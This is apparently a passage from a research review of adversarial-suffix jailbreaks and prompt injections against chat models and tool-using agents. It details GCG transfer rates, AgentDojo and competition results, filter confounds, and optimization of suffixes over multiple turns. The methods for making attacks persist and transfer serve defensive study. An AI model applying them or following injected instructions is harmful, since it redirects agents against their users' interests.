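If refusal depends on connectivity minus push, earlier turns in a conversation can help or hinder a suffix by changing either. Some evidence from experiments without suffixes suggests that harmless turns lower connectivity a little. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method that adjusts activations when they indicate refusal, was triggered by 93.0% of harmful requests sent on their own and 89.5% of those sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studied attacks that approach a harmful request gradually, and found that including earlier turns moved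 the model's representations toward those of harmless conversations. If a suffix's push stays the same, which is untested, the suffix should work more often after such turns and might work less often after a history full of refusals.

Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat so that it could no longer represent the refusal direction. The edited model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. The system prompt made little difference to a similarly edited Qwen model. So on some models, earlier text such as a system prompt can prevent harmful answers even when the refusal direction plays no part, and a suffix that cancelled the direction completely might still fail there.

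If the attention account is right, a long history could weaken a suffix by drawing attention away from it, because the attention weights at each token add up to 1. Suppose a suffix gets 80% of the attention at the last template token and the request gets 20%. If a history of 2,000 tokens adds as much raw weight as the request, the suffix's share falls to 67%. If the history adds ten times as much raw weight as the request, the share falls to 27%. However, a suffix at the end of the current message still sits right next to the template tokens, and the search may have found tokens that draw attention whatever comes before them, in which case the history would matter little. Testing this would take little compute, because measuring dominance requires only one pass through the model and no generated reply.

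Similarity between two models on single harmless prompts predicts shared weaknesses in long conversations only if the models also process those conversations similarly. Angell and colleagues measured only single prompts, so this is also untested. In a real conversation the two models would also write different replies, so by the fifth turn the same suffix would follow a different history in each.

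## Trials on commercial models and tool-using agents

An AI agent can build up a long history from a single user message. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read email or make bank transfers. The user sets a task and the model writes a tool call. Software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then reads the whole input again and chooses its next step. If $a_k$ is what the model writes at step $k$ and $o_k$ is the tool's output, the history grows as

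$$h_{k+1} = (h_k, a_k, o_k).$$

This has the same form as the equation for conversations, with the tool in the user's place.

Tool outputs often contain text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, hoping the agent will follow it when a tool fetches the text. Markers in the chat template label the text as tool output, but the model processes it the same way as the user's request.

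A jailbreak only has to make the model answer, while an injection has to make the agent carry out a specific action with the right details, such as a payment to the attacker's account. Getting the agent to begin its reply by agreeing is therefore not enough. An injection's success is also easier to judge, because a program can check whether the payment went through.

### Attacks from Qwen3-4B on seven other models

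In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether GCG attacks made on a small open model also work on larger and commercial ones. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. They took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of the four settings, which gave 80 pairs. In one pair, the user asks who is coming to an event, and an entry in the calendar tells the agent to email a stranger.

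The researchers ran the search on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Over 800 steps, GCG looked for a 15-token prefix and a 15-token suffix to put around the attacker's instruction, aiming for a reply that agrees to the instruction. When the researchers put all 30 tokens after the instruction, about 3% of attacks on the office tasks succeeded, compared with about 14% for the split version. A suffix alone would probably have done worse in the transfer tests too.

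The single-task version ran a separate search for each pair, which assumes the attacker knows the user's request and what the tools will return. The universal version searched for one prefix and suffix that worked across 18 pairs from three of the settings, leaving out travel. These pairs have different user requests and tool outputs, so the universal search averaged over conversation histories as well as attacker goals, which GCG searches rarely do.

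Hofer and colleagues ran each search with four random seeds and tested each result six times. On Qwen3-4B, the single-task attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time and the universal ones 24.1%. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) gives baselines for the same comparison. The attacker's instruction succeeded 11.2% of the time with nothing added and 9.7% with random tokens around it, so the search roughly doubled the success rate.

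To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 pairs for which the attacks had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. They tried the same strings, without further optimization, on seven other models. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
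| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | below 2 | below 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2 | below 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

On Qwen3-32B, the single-task attacks kept 40% of their original success rate and the universal attacks kept 76%. Even the 235-billion-parameter models, almost sixty times the size of the source model, remained fairly vulnerable. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier to transfer is mainly a difference in model family, not size alone.

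The selection of pairs raised all of these rates. The single-task attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on the 20 chosen pairs but only 23.0% on all 80, so transfer would probably look weaker on an unselected set. Against GPT-5, the transferred attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on the full 80 pairs.

Each rate in the table comes from about 480 runs, so the 7.7% on Gemini is around 37 successes and the 1.9% is around nine. But the universal attacks use only four different strings, one for each seed. If one string caused all 37 successes, it worked in about 31% of its runs on Gemini and the other three never worked. This difference would matter to an attacker, but it can't be seen from the average.

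The transfer comparison has no baseline for the bare instruction on the same 20 pairs. Chen and colleagues found that a bare instruction worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.53% of 949 AgentDojo pairs, so the optimized tokens probably helped. But one of AgentDojo's handwritten templates, which requires no search, succeeded on 23.6% of those 949 pairs. The task sets differ, but the transfer result of 7.7% on a favorable selection is modest by comparison.

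The universal attacks transferred better, although they were weaker on the source model. Hofer and colleagues suggest that, as in the earlier Llama 2 results, optimizing over many tasks helps the search avoid poor solutions. The conversation history may also matter. Each agent writes its own tool calls before it reaches the injected text, so changing the model usually changes the history too, and a string that had to work in 18 contexts may tolerate that better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model and the history changed together.

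### Giving every model the same history

A large public competition came closer to changing only the model. For each scenario, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, gave every model the same prepared transcript of earlier turns and tool calls, with a gap for the attacker's text. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply.

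The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a large open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

Selection may explain much of this asymmetry. An attack that beats a resistant model is likely to be strong in general, because weaker attacks tend to fail on that model. Participants could also adapt an idea that worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look easier than it is. Some attacks also succeed only by luck, since many failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model they had beaten.

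The total for each model includes attacks that participants originally made on it. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks originally made on it worked again, and these make up roughly a third or more of its total.

Other work with readable attacks shows a similar asymmetry. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studies instructions hidden in scientific papers to make AI reviewers give higher scores. Instructions optimized on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's scores by 2.72 points, while those optimized on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), jailbreak prompts from the more resistant open models transferred better to five commercial models, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the most susceptible.

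These results make the failure of the GCG attacks on GPT-5 and Claude harder to interpret. The strings may have failed because they are jumbles of tokens that work only on Qwen, or because Qwen3-4B is so easy to attack that weak strings were enough to succeed on it. Readable text is not enough to make an attack transfer, since the attacks from Qwen3 VL were readable and also failed on Claude. A GCG search on a more resistant open model, or on several models at once, would help decide between these explanations. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that using a single source model is a limitation.

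### Attacks fitted to the target

The transferred strings broke GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues had more success with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes readable injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best attempts. TAP needs no access to the target's weights. With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, it succeeded 4.5% of the time in its single-task version and 4.7% in its universal version. At least one of four attempts with the universal version succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. It never succeeded on the travel tasks, which its search had not used.

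Chen and colleagues used a method called AutoInject to fit suffixes to commercial models. A small language model writes the suffixes, and reinforcement learning rewards it when one succeeds. Early suffixes nearly always fail, so a second model also compares each new one with the best so far to give the first model something to learn from. The table shows success rates in percent. The Claude figures come from the 144 banking pairs and the others from all 949 pairs.

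| Target | Bare instruction | Best of six fixed templates | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 23.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 5.7 | 12.6 |

AutoInject could query the target up to 260 times for each pair, while a fixed template got one try, which explains part of the gap. The extra tries don't explain all of it, because on Qwen3-4B AutoInject reached 42.5%, while a random search with the same query limit reached 30.0%.

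Chen and colleagues also optimized suffixes on GPT-5-nano and tried them unchanged on other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the suffixes succeeded 1.7% of the time across 16 banking tasks that shared one attacker goal, and 55.8% of the time across eight pairs drawn from all four settings. Eight pairs are too few for a good estimate of how often such suffixes work in general, but because both tests used the same two models, the contrast shows how much a transfer rate can depend on the tasks.

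More attempts also help an attacker against models that resist most single attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so attacks must have succeeded far more often in some scenarios than in others.

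A model trained to resist prompt injections can still resist old attacks better than new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained this way. Ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training.

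### What a failure on a closed system can mean

A tester who sends an attack to a commercial service tests everything the company has put around the model. Let $a$ be the success rate on the model alone, and $q$ the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filters let through. The tester measures

$$m = q\,a.$$

A measured rate of 1% could come from an unfiltered model that resists 99% of attacks, or from a model on which half of all attacks succeed, with filters that stop 98% of the successful ones. More tests would measure $m$ more precisely but would not separate $q$ from $a$.

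Developers can test their models without filters, as Anthropic did for the Claude Opus 5 system card, a safety document it published with the model in July 2026. In 129 simulated browser tasks with ten attempts each, injections succeeded 29.7% of the time on Claude Mythos 5 and 3.7% on Opus 5, both with extended thinking. When Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which check both incoming tool results and outgoing tool calls, no attack succeeded on either model. An outsider who could test only the protected versions could not have known that Mythos 5 was eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5 without those safeguards.

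The same ambiguity affects published transfer results. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), most of the attacks tried on GPT-5 never succeeded, while the strongest had a success rate of 18.67%. The paper attributes the low rates mainly to a separate filter that commercial platforms apply to finished replies. That is plausible, but the success rates alone can't confirm it. Chen and colleagues accessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a reseller that added an Amazon filter, and they suspect this filter lowered their success rate.

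Companies can also start the conversation with a system prompt hidden from outside testers. The default system prompt prevented most harmful answers from the edited Llama 2 model, so hidden instructions could account for a large difference between two services.

A patch may stop a known attack without making the model generally more robust. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks that had beaten their models, so a later model that resists them may have learned to recognize only those attacks. An undisclosed update can also stop a string from working by changing the model's weights. The added weights in *Snare* blocked almost all transfer in both directions, but they were a deliberate defense, so an ordinary update might have less effect.

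Agents can fail to carry out an attack for reasons unrelated to security. GPT-5 often responded to injections by asking for more details. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same so consistently that it broke the AgentDojo procedure, which requires the agent to act at once. In a real product, the user might answer the question and the attack might continue. An agent that gives up on its tasks also looks secure. Help Net Security describes a filter that blocked slightly more attacks than the hardened model did, but with the filter, the agent could finish only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

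Testers can rule out some of these causes by using a dated version of the model and by running, on the same day, a bare instruction and an attack known to work. They can also attach the optimized tokens to a harmless request to see whether a filter reacts to the tokens themselves. Successes are easier to interpret than failures because a success shows that the attack got past the whole system, whatever protections it had.

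### Models released in 2026

No published trial appears to have tested a text suffix optimized on an open model, unchanged, on a commercial model released in 2026. Recent papers on suffixes mostly test older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B and reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two older Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (November 2026) tests transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

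Studies of newer systems test other kinds of attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests altered images on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker. The study switched attacker models before testing Claude Fable 5.1, so differences between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 results may come from the attacker.

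Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports tests using attacks that carried over from other models, but none of them tests suffixes separately. One test uses 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the public competition, selected because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8 and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through public services that may have had some. If those safeguards blocked some attacks, the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol without them would be higher than 20.0%.

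For coding tasks, Anthropic used an automated attacker trained on earlier models. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 and 7.03% on Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the attacker was fitted to Opus 4.8 and only transferred to Opus 5, so some of the apparent improvement would disappear against an attacker trained on Opus 5.

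OpenAI has also moved away from fixed tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness evaluations, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find new weaknesses.

Results for one company can change quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the original competition, at 8.5% of attempts. In a later Gray Swan comparison, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, with a 2.3% attack success rate within 15 attacks. Open models still varied widely. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two Gemini figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different attacks and scenarios.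 But the change in ranking is a good reason not to assume that the 7.7% transfer rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or the rates below 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply to their successors.

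## Suffix experiments inside conversations

The agent trials changed the model and the conversation history together, so they can't show how earlier turns affect a suffix's performance. That would require keeping the model and suffix fixed and varying only the preceding conversation. Apparently nobody has published such a test for a universal jailbreak suffix. In the closest experiments, researchers searched for a new string in each conversation, reused a fixed string under rather artificial conditions, or left a suffix in the first message and tracked its effect on later answers.

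### Attacks after harmless turns

Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023) attacked chat models partway through conversations. They took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of example chats, and cut each one off after a random number of rounds. The attacker could write anything in the next user message but could not edit the earlier turns or the template markers, including the one that starts the model's reply. Earlier work had often let the attacker choose the tokens immediately before the model's output, which makes an attack much easier.

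The attacker could use up to 30 tokens to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA improves a string by swapping its tokens, much as GCG does. GBDA replaces the choice of each token with a set of adjustable probabilities, which ordinary gradient descent can optimize. The researchers placed the adversarial tokens either before or after the user's question. The table gives the success rates in percent.

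| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

On LLaMA, moving the adversarial tokens from before the question to after it raised ARCA's success rate from 2% to 61%. Having just one question between the tokens and the reply stopped nearly every attack. On Vicuna, the same change raised the rate only from 6% to 8%, a difference within the margin of error, so distance from the reply can't have been the main obstacle there.

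These rates are upper estimates of harm because the judge checked only whether the toxic phrase appeared in the reply. In one case Vicuna swore at the user, then explained that it was joking and offered to help.

The study ran a separate search for each conversation, with the earlier turns already in place. It therefore measures how hard it is to find a string that works after a given history. It doesn't measure transfer, because no string from one conversation was tried in another. It also has no comparison without earlier turns, so we can't tell whether a history made the search harder.

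### Working strings that the searches missed

Vicuna's low rates could mean that it resisted the attacks, or that the searches were too weak to find adversarial strings that existed. Carlini and colleagues checked the second possibility by running the searches on problems with known solutions.

They built these problems with GPT-2, which takes little compute to run. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of a short piece of Wikipedia text and recorded which token the model produced next each time. After the word "Barack", the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but if the preceding text has opened a square bracket, it may close the bracket instead. The researchers looked for such rare continuations, which only about one sequence in a million produces. They then gave ARCA and GBDA the same text and the same number of tokens, and had them search for any sequence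 that produces the rare continuation.

Brute force had already found at least one solution to every problem. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. A failure by either method is therefore very weak evidence that no working string exists.

The problems involve harmless text, and the attacker's tokens come before the fixed text, which was also the harder position in the toxicity test. The problems show that the searches were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break aligned text models. GCG confirmed this within the year, when a single suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, although only at the start of a conversation.

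A search that fails late in a conversation leaves the same doubt about the model.

### Fixed strings in new conversations

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tested strings that had not been optimized for any conversation. They started from the trigger method of Wallace and colleagues and searched for strings that elicit toxic output. They had DialoGPT, an early chatbot without refusal training, generate 100 ten-turn conversations, half on neutral topics from a Wikipedia-based dataset and half on more sensitive topics from Reddit. They always inserted the attack in the third turn.

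Human raters judged about 20% of the replies to these triggers toxic. They gave similar ratings to replies to an attack that took the conversation history into account. In that attack, the researchers gave DialoGPT the conversation so far and a single trigger word, had it write several possible messages, and sent the most toxic one. Using the history made the messages far more natural but apparently no more effective.

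A fixed trigger can therefore still work when the topic changes, at least on a weak model. But DialoGPT didn't tend to refuse, so the trigger had no refusals to overcome. Toxic messages also tend to provoke toxic replies on their own, so some of the 20% may have little to do with the search. Every attack came in the third turn, so the conversations varied in subject but not in length.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a jailbreak suffix with histories of different lengths. It studies prompts that contain a long invented dialogue in which an assistant willingly answers one harmful question after another. The more exchanges the dialogue contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern and answer the real question at the end. In one experiment, the researchers also attached a GCG suffix to each question.

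The suffix made a harmful reply far more probable when the prompt contained no invented exchanges, but its effect was much smaller when there were dozens. Anil and colleagues speculate that the suffix works only at a particular place in the prompt and loses its effect as added exchanges move it.

Another explanation is that the dialogue already makes a harmful reply likely, so the suffix can add less. A separate test provides some evidence against this. In that test, a readable instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase raised the probability of a harmful reply at every dialogue length, so the suffix may have been able to raise it too.

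In the odds formula based on the work of Wolf and colleagues, the invented exchanges raise the term for the history, while the term for the suffix seems to shrink. The example in that earlier section held the suffix's term constant, which now looks too simple. However, this dialogue is an unusual history. Another model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, wrote the exchanges in advance, and the assistant complies in all of them. Anil and colleagues then sent the whole dialogue as a single query. A real conversation with a few refusals might affect the suffix quite differently.

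### One question asked three times

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, published in October 2026, has the most direct measurements of how long a suffix keeps working after the attacker sends it, though they involve false facts rather than harmful requests.

The user gives the model a passage containing a false statement, for example that the BBC develops macOS, and asks who develops macOS. The model still correctly answers "Apple". GCG then searches for 20 tokens to add to the end of the passage so that the model answers "BBC". The tokens are a suffix of the passage but come before the question, the position where Carlini and colleagues had found LLaMA difficult to attack.

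The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, keeping only the passages that had not made each model give the false answer, between 180 and 254 per model. They then ran a separate 100-step search for a suffix for each passage. With these suffixes, Llama gave the false answer every time, Mistral 98.0% of the time and Gemma 97.8%. With twenty random tokens in the same place, the rates were 29.0% for Llama and about 6% for the other two, so most of the effect came from the search.

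The suffix mostly makes the model go along with whatever the passage claims, rather than say a particular answer such as "BBC". When the researchers blanked out the false answer throughout the passage but kept the suffix, the models gave that answer only 12% to 15% of the time. When the researchers replaced the false answer with another name, such as Siemens for an organization, Llama gave the new name 90.3% of the time, Mistral 73.6% and Gemma 59.4%. Without the suffix, none of the models gave the new name more than 8% of the time.

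To test persistence, the researchers asked the same question again in the second and third turns, leaving the passage and the suffix only in the first message. They compared the suffix with a plain instruction in the same position, using the best of ten wordings for each model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still gave the false answer, counting only passages on which both the suffix and the instruction had worked in the first turn.

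| Model | Passages | Suffix, turn 2 | Suffix, turn 3 | Instruction, turn 2 | Instruction, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 207 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 81.2 | 97.1 |
| Mistral | 165 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| Gemma | 170 | 32.4 | 30.6 | 51.8 | 67.6 |

On Llama, a suffix that worked every time in the first turn lost most of its effect by the second. Llama's later replies often retracted the false answer as wrong, even though nothing in the conversation had challenged it. The effect hardly faded on Mistral. On Llama and Gemma, nearly all of the loss occurred between the first and second turns.

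The instruction shows that Llama can repeat a false answer. The difference may arise because an instruction to follow the passage makes as much sense in the third turn as in the first, whereas the search tuned the suffix to one answer at one point in the text. Gemma also fits this pattern, but Mistral does not.

These rates also combine the effect of the suffix with the effect of Mistral's own false answer, because both are in the model's input by the second turn. If Mistral tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers, it would repeat the false one even if the suffix had stopped working. Deleting the suffix before the second turn, while keeping the false answer, would show how much each contributes.

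### Searching over two turns at once

The researchers then put the second turn into the search. Let $d$ be the passage, $s$ the suffix, $q$ the question, $r_1$ the model's first reply and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ the tokens of the false answer. The losses for the two turns are

$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_M(t_j \mid d, s, q, t_{1:j-1}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2(s) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_M(t_j \mid d, s, q, r_1, q, t_{1:j-1}),$$

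and the search minimizes their average,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{turn}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_1(s) + \mathcal{L}_2(s)\right).$$

This resembles averaging over prompts to find a universal suffix, except that the two terms have different histories. The history in $\mathcal{L}_2$ includes the suffix, so the search affects the conversation as well as the reply.

The researchers ran this search for 150 steps on each passage where the original suffix had worked in the first turn but failed in the second. For comparison, they ran another 150 steps per passage on the first turn alone. The table again shows the percentage of cases in which the model still gave the false answer.

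| Model | Passages | First turn only: turn 2 | First turn only: turn 3 | Both turns: turn 2 | Both turns: turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48 | 14.6 | 8.3 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Mistral | 38 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma | 25 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

These passages had failed with one particular suffix, and some of them would do better with any other, so only the gain beyond that from more search on the first turn can count as the effect of including the second turn. On Mistral, more search on the first turn made 20 of the 38 passages succeed, and including the second turn raised that number by nine, or 24 points. The further gain was 56 points on Gemma and 81 points on Llama, where the number of successful passages rose from 7 of 48 to 46.

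The effect also lasted into the third turn, which the search had not included. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the third turn only repeated the second turn's question, so it was a fairly easy test.

The Llama result shows that suffixes lasting several turns exist and take only 150 steps to find. GCG had not found them earlier because its loss did not reward them. The 17.4% therefore describes only the suffixes GCG had found, and does not show that a model is safe from others.

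*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* reports a similar result for related questions. For example, a model that believes the BBC develops macOS should also say that the developer is in the United Kingdom. Suffixes optimized on the original question alone carried over to 16.3% of such follow-up questions on Llama and 41.1% on Mistral. When the search included several follow-up questions, the rates on other follow-up questions rose to 68.4% and 67.4%. On Gemma, suffixes optimized on the original question alone already reached 76.5%, so a suffix's effect isn't always limited to the inputs used to optimize it.

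### From false facts to refusals

It is unclear how much of this applies to jailbreaks. Llama seems to correct false answers by checking them against facts learned in training, but a model that has answered a harmful request has no factual error to correct. It might still return to refusing, or it might keep complying, as models do after the invented dialogues of Anil and colleagues.

Asking the same question again is also a very mild test of persistence, because the user never changes the subject, argues, or adds new information. The two-turn experiment used small samples, and each persistence result comes from a single run. An AI judge scored the answers. Its scores agreed closely with a human reader's on first-turn answers, but nobody checked its scores on later turns by hand.

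For each model, the researchers optimized one universal suffix on 20 passages and tested it on other passages, but only in the first turn. These suffixes worked 96.9% of the time on Llama, 85.9% on Mistral and 90.8% on Gemma. The persistence results all come from suffixes made for a single passage, so they don't show whether a universal suffix would fade faster or more slowly.

An experiment on cross-history transfer could use many of the same methods. The tester would send a fixed set of harmful requests after many different conversations, once with a universal jailbreak suffix and once without it. Both versions must use the same conversations because earlier turns alone can change how often a model complies. To separate the effects of length and content, some of the conversations should be equally long but contain refusals, compliant answers, or neither. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*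 showed that including one later turn in the search can make a large difference, and work on images extends the idea to many lengths of history.

### Before or after the request

Anil and colleagues suspected that their suffix had failed because its position changed. As a conversation grows, a suffix in the newest message comes later in the text but stays just before the reply, while a suffix in an old message gets further from the reply with every turn. Experiments on single messages can test whether position matters at all, but they don't reproduce either situation.

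*Beyond Suffixes* tests GCG strings placed before or after the request, using 100 AdvBench requests and five open models. For the columns marked "either", the researchers tried each string in both positions and counted a success if at least one worked. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Made for the front, tried there | Same strings, either | Made for the end, tried there | Same strings, either |
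|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Strings clearly worked better before the request on Qwen and after it on Mistral. ARCA's sharp drop in performance on LLaMA when its tokens came before the question therefore does not generalize, and a stronger search can succeed despite the extra distance.

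The "either" columns count a success if the suffix worked in its original position or the new one, so they show only how many successes the new position added, not how often the suffix works there. On Mistral, moving the suffixes to the front added no successes, but they could have worked there on anywhere from none to all of the same 94 requests.

Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 worked on 73% of requests to Vicuna in at least one position. Moving them from the end of the message, where the search had put them, to the front accounted for 49 of those percentage points, so they must have worked on 24% of requests at the end and at least 49% at the front. Suffixes from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral also did better on Vicuna after the move. A tester who tried the suffixes only at the end would have badly underestimated how well they transfer.

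The reason they did better is less clear. Strings optimized for the front of a request also worked on roughly half of Vicuna's requests, whichever model the search had used. Almost any odd text before a request may confuse Vicuna, in which case the optimized tokens matter little. Comparing them with random tokens in the same position would test this.

### Other places in the message

An attacker can also scatter adversarial tokens through the request. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) treated the start, the end and every gap between two tokens as a slot, so a request of 19 tokens has 20 slots. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they inserted five tokens into one slot at a time and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The slot with the lowest final loss varied across requests and was never the end of the message.

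The scan supports only the narrow conclusion that the end of the message has no special advantage for the search. If all 20 slots were equally good, the end would be the best slot for about 5% of requests, and it would be the best for none of 50 requests about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50}$). The scan also measured the loss after a short search with few tokens, and did not count successful attacks.

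Jeong and colleagues found that attention could predict which slots were better. They scored each slot by the average attention its tokens receive from the template tokens before the reply, summed over the upper half of the model's layers. Slots with higher scores tended to have a lower loss after the search. For most requests, the scores before and after the search correlated at between 0.4 and 0.9, so the request largely determines which slots are promising.

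Their attack measures all the slots in one pass of about 200 milliseconds and divides its tokens among the best slots. They report success rates 14% higher on average than those of comparable GCG attacks, and 42% higher against defenses that filter the input.

This agrees with the attention hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues describe for suffixes, but a result in *Beyond Suffixes* fits less well. In successful attacks with the adversarial string before the request, the reply's tokens still attended more to the request than to the string in most layers. The two studies measured attention from different tokens, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, attention seems to predict an attack's success less reliably when the string is further from the reply.

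If the best slots depend on the request, they may also depend on the conversation before it. None of these studies added earlier turns, so a slot that looks promising in an opening message might not be promising in the fifth. An attacker in a real chat can also only use slots in the user's own messages, because they can't edit the model's replies.

### A safety signal among other turns

Most of what researchers know about refusal inside models comes from single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one signal found in single prompts can also identify harmful conversations. The study uses GradSafe, a detector that pairs a message with the opening "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that opening with respect to some of the model's weights. Harmful messages tend to produce gradients in a common direction,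 so the detector scores each message by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested how well the detector separated 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from harmless ones. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.98 when an AI had written the harmless conversations, but 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations wrongly flagged 91% of the WildChat ones. Neat, friendly artificial chats may therefore be a poor substitute for real ones when testing a suffix after earlier conversation.

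Those figures come from scoring three user messages together. Scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score gave 0.81, and scoring all the user's messages as one text gave 0.74. The researchers think that harmless text dilutes the signal. But on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring all the messages together worked best, though the detector did little better than guessing, at 0.56 to 0.59. For 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, a method that approaches a harmful request gradually, the three-message figure fell to 0.31 on Llama, so the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats.

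None of these attacks used an optimized suffix, and the detector processed only the user's messages, so the study doesn't show whether a suffix still pushes a model away from refusal in the tenth turn. But it does make the predictions from single-prompt measurements less reliable, because extra context changed the signal in different directions on Llama and Qwen.

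## Image attacks trained on many conversation histories

The longest tests of whether a fixed attack keeps working throughout a conversation use images rather than text suffixes. A vision-language model accepts both images and text, and an image sent with the first message normally stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. An attacker who alters that image can therefore influence an answer many turns later without sending anything else.

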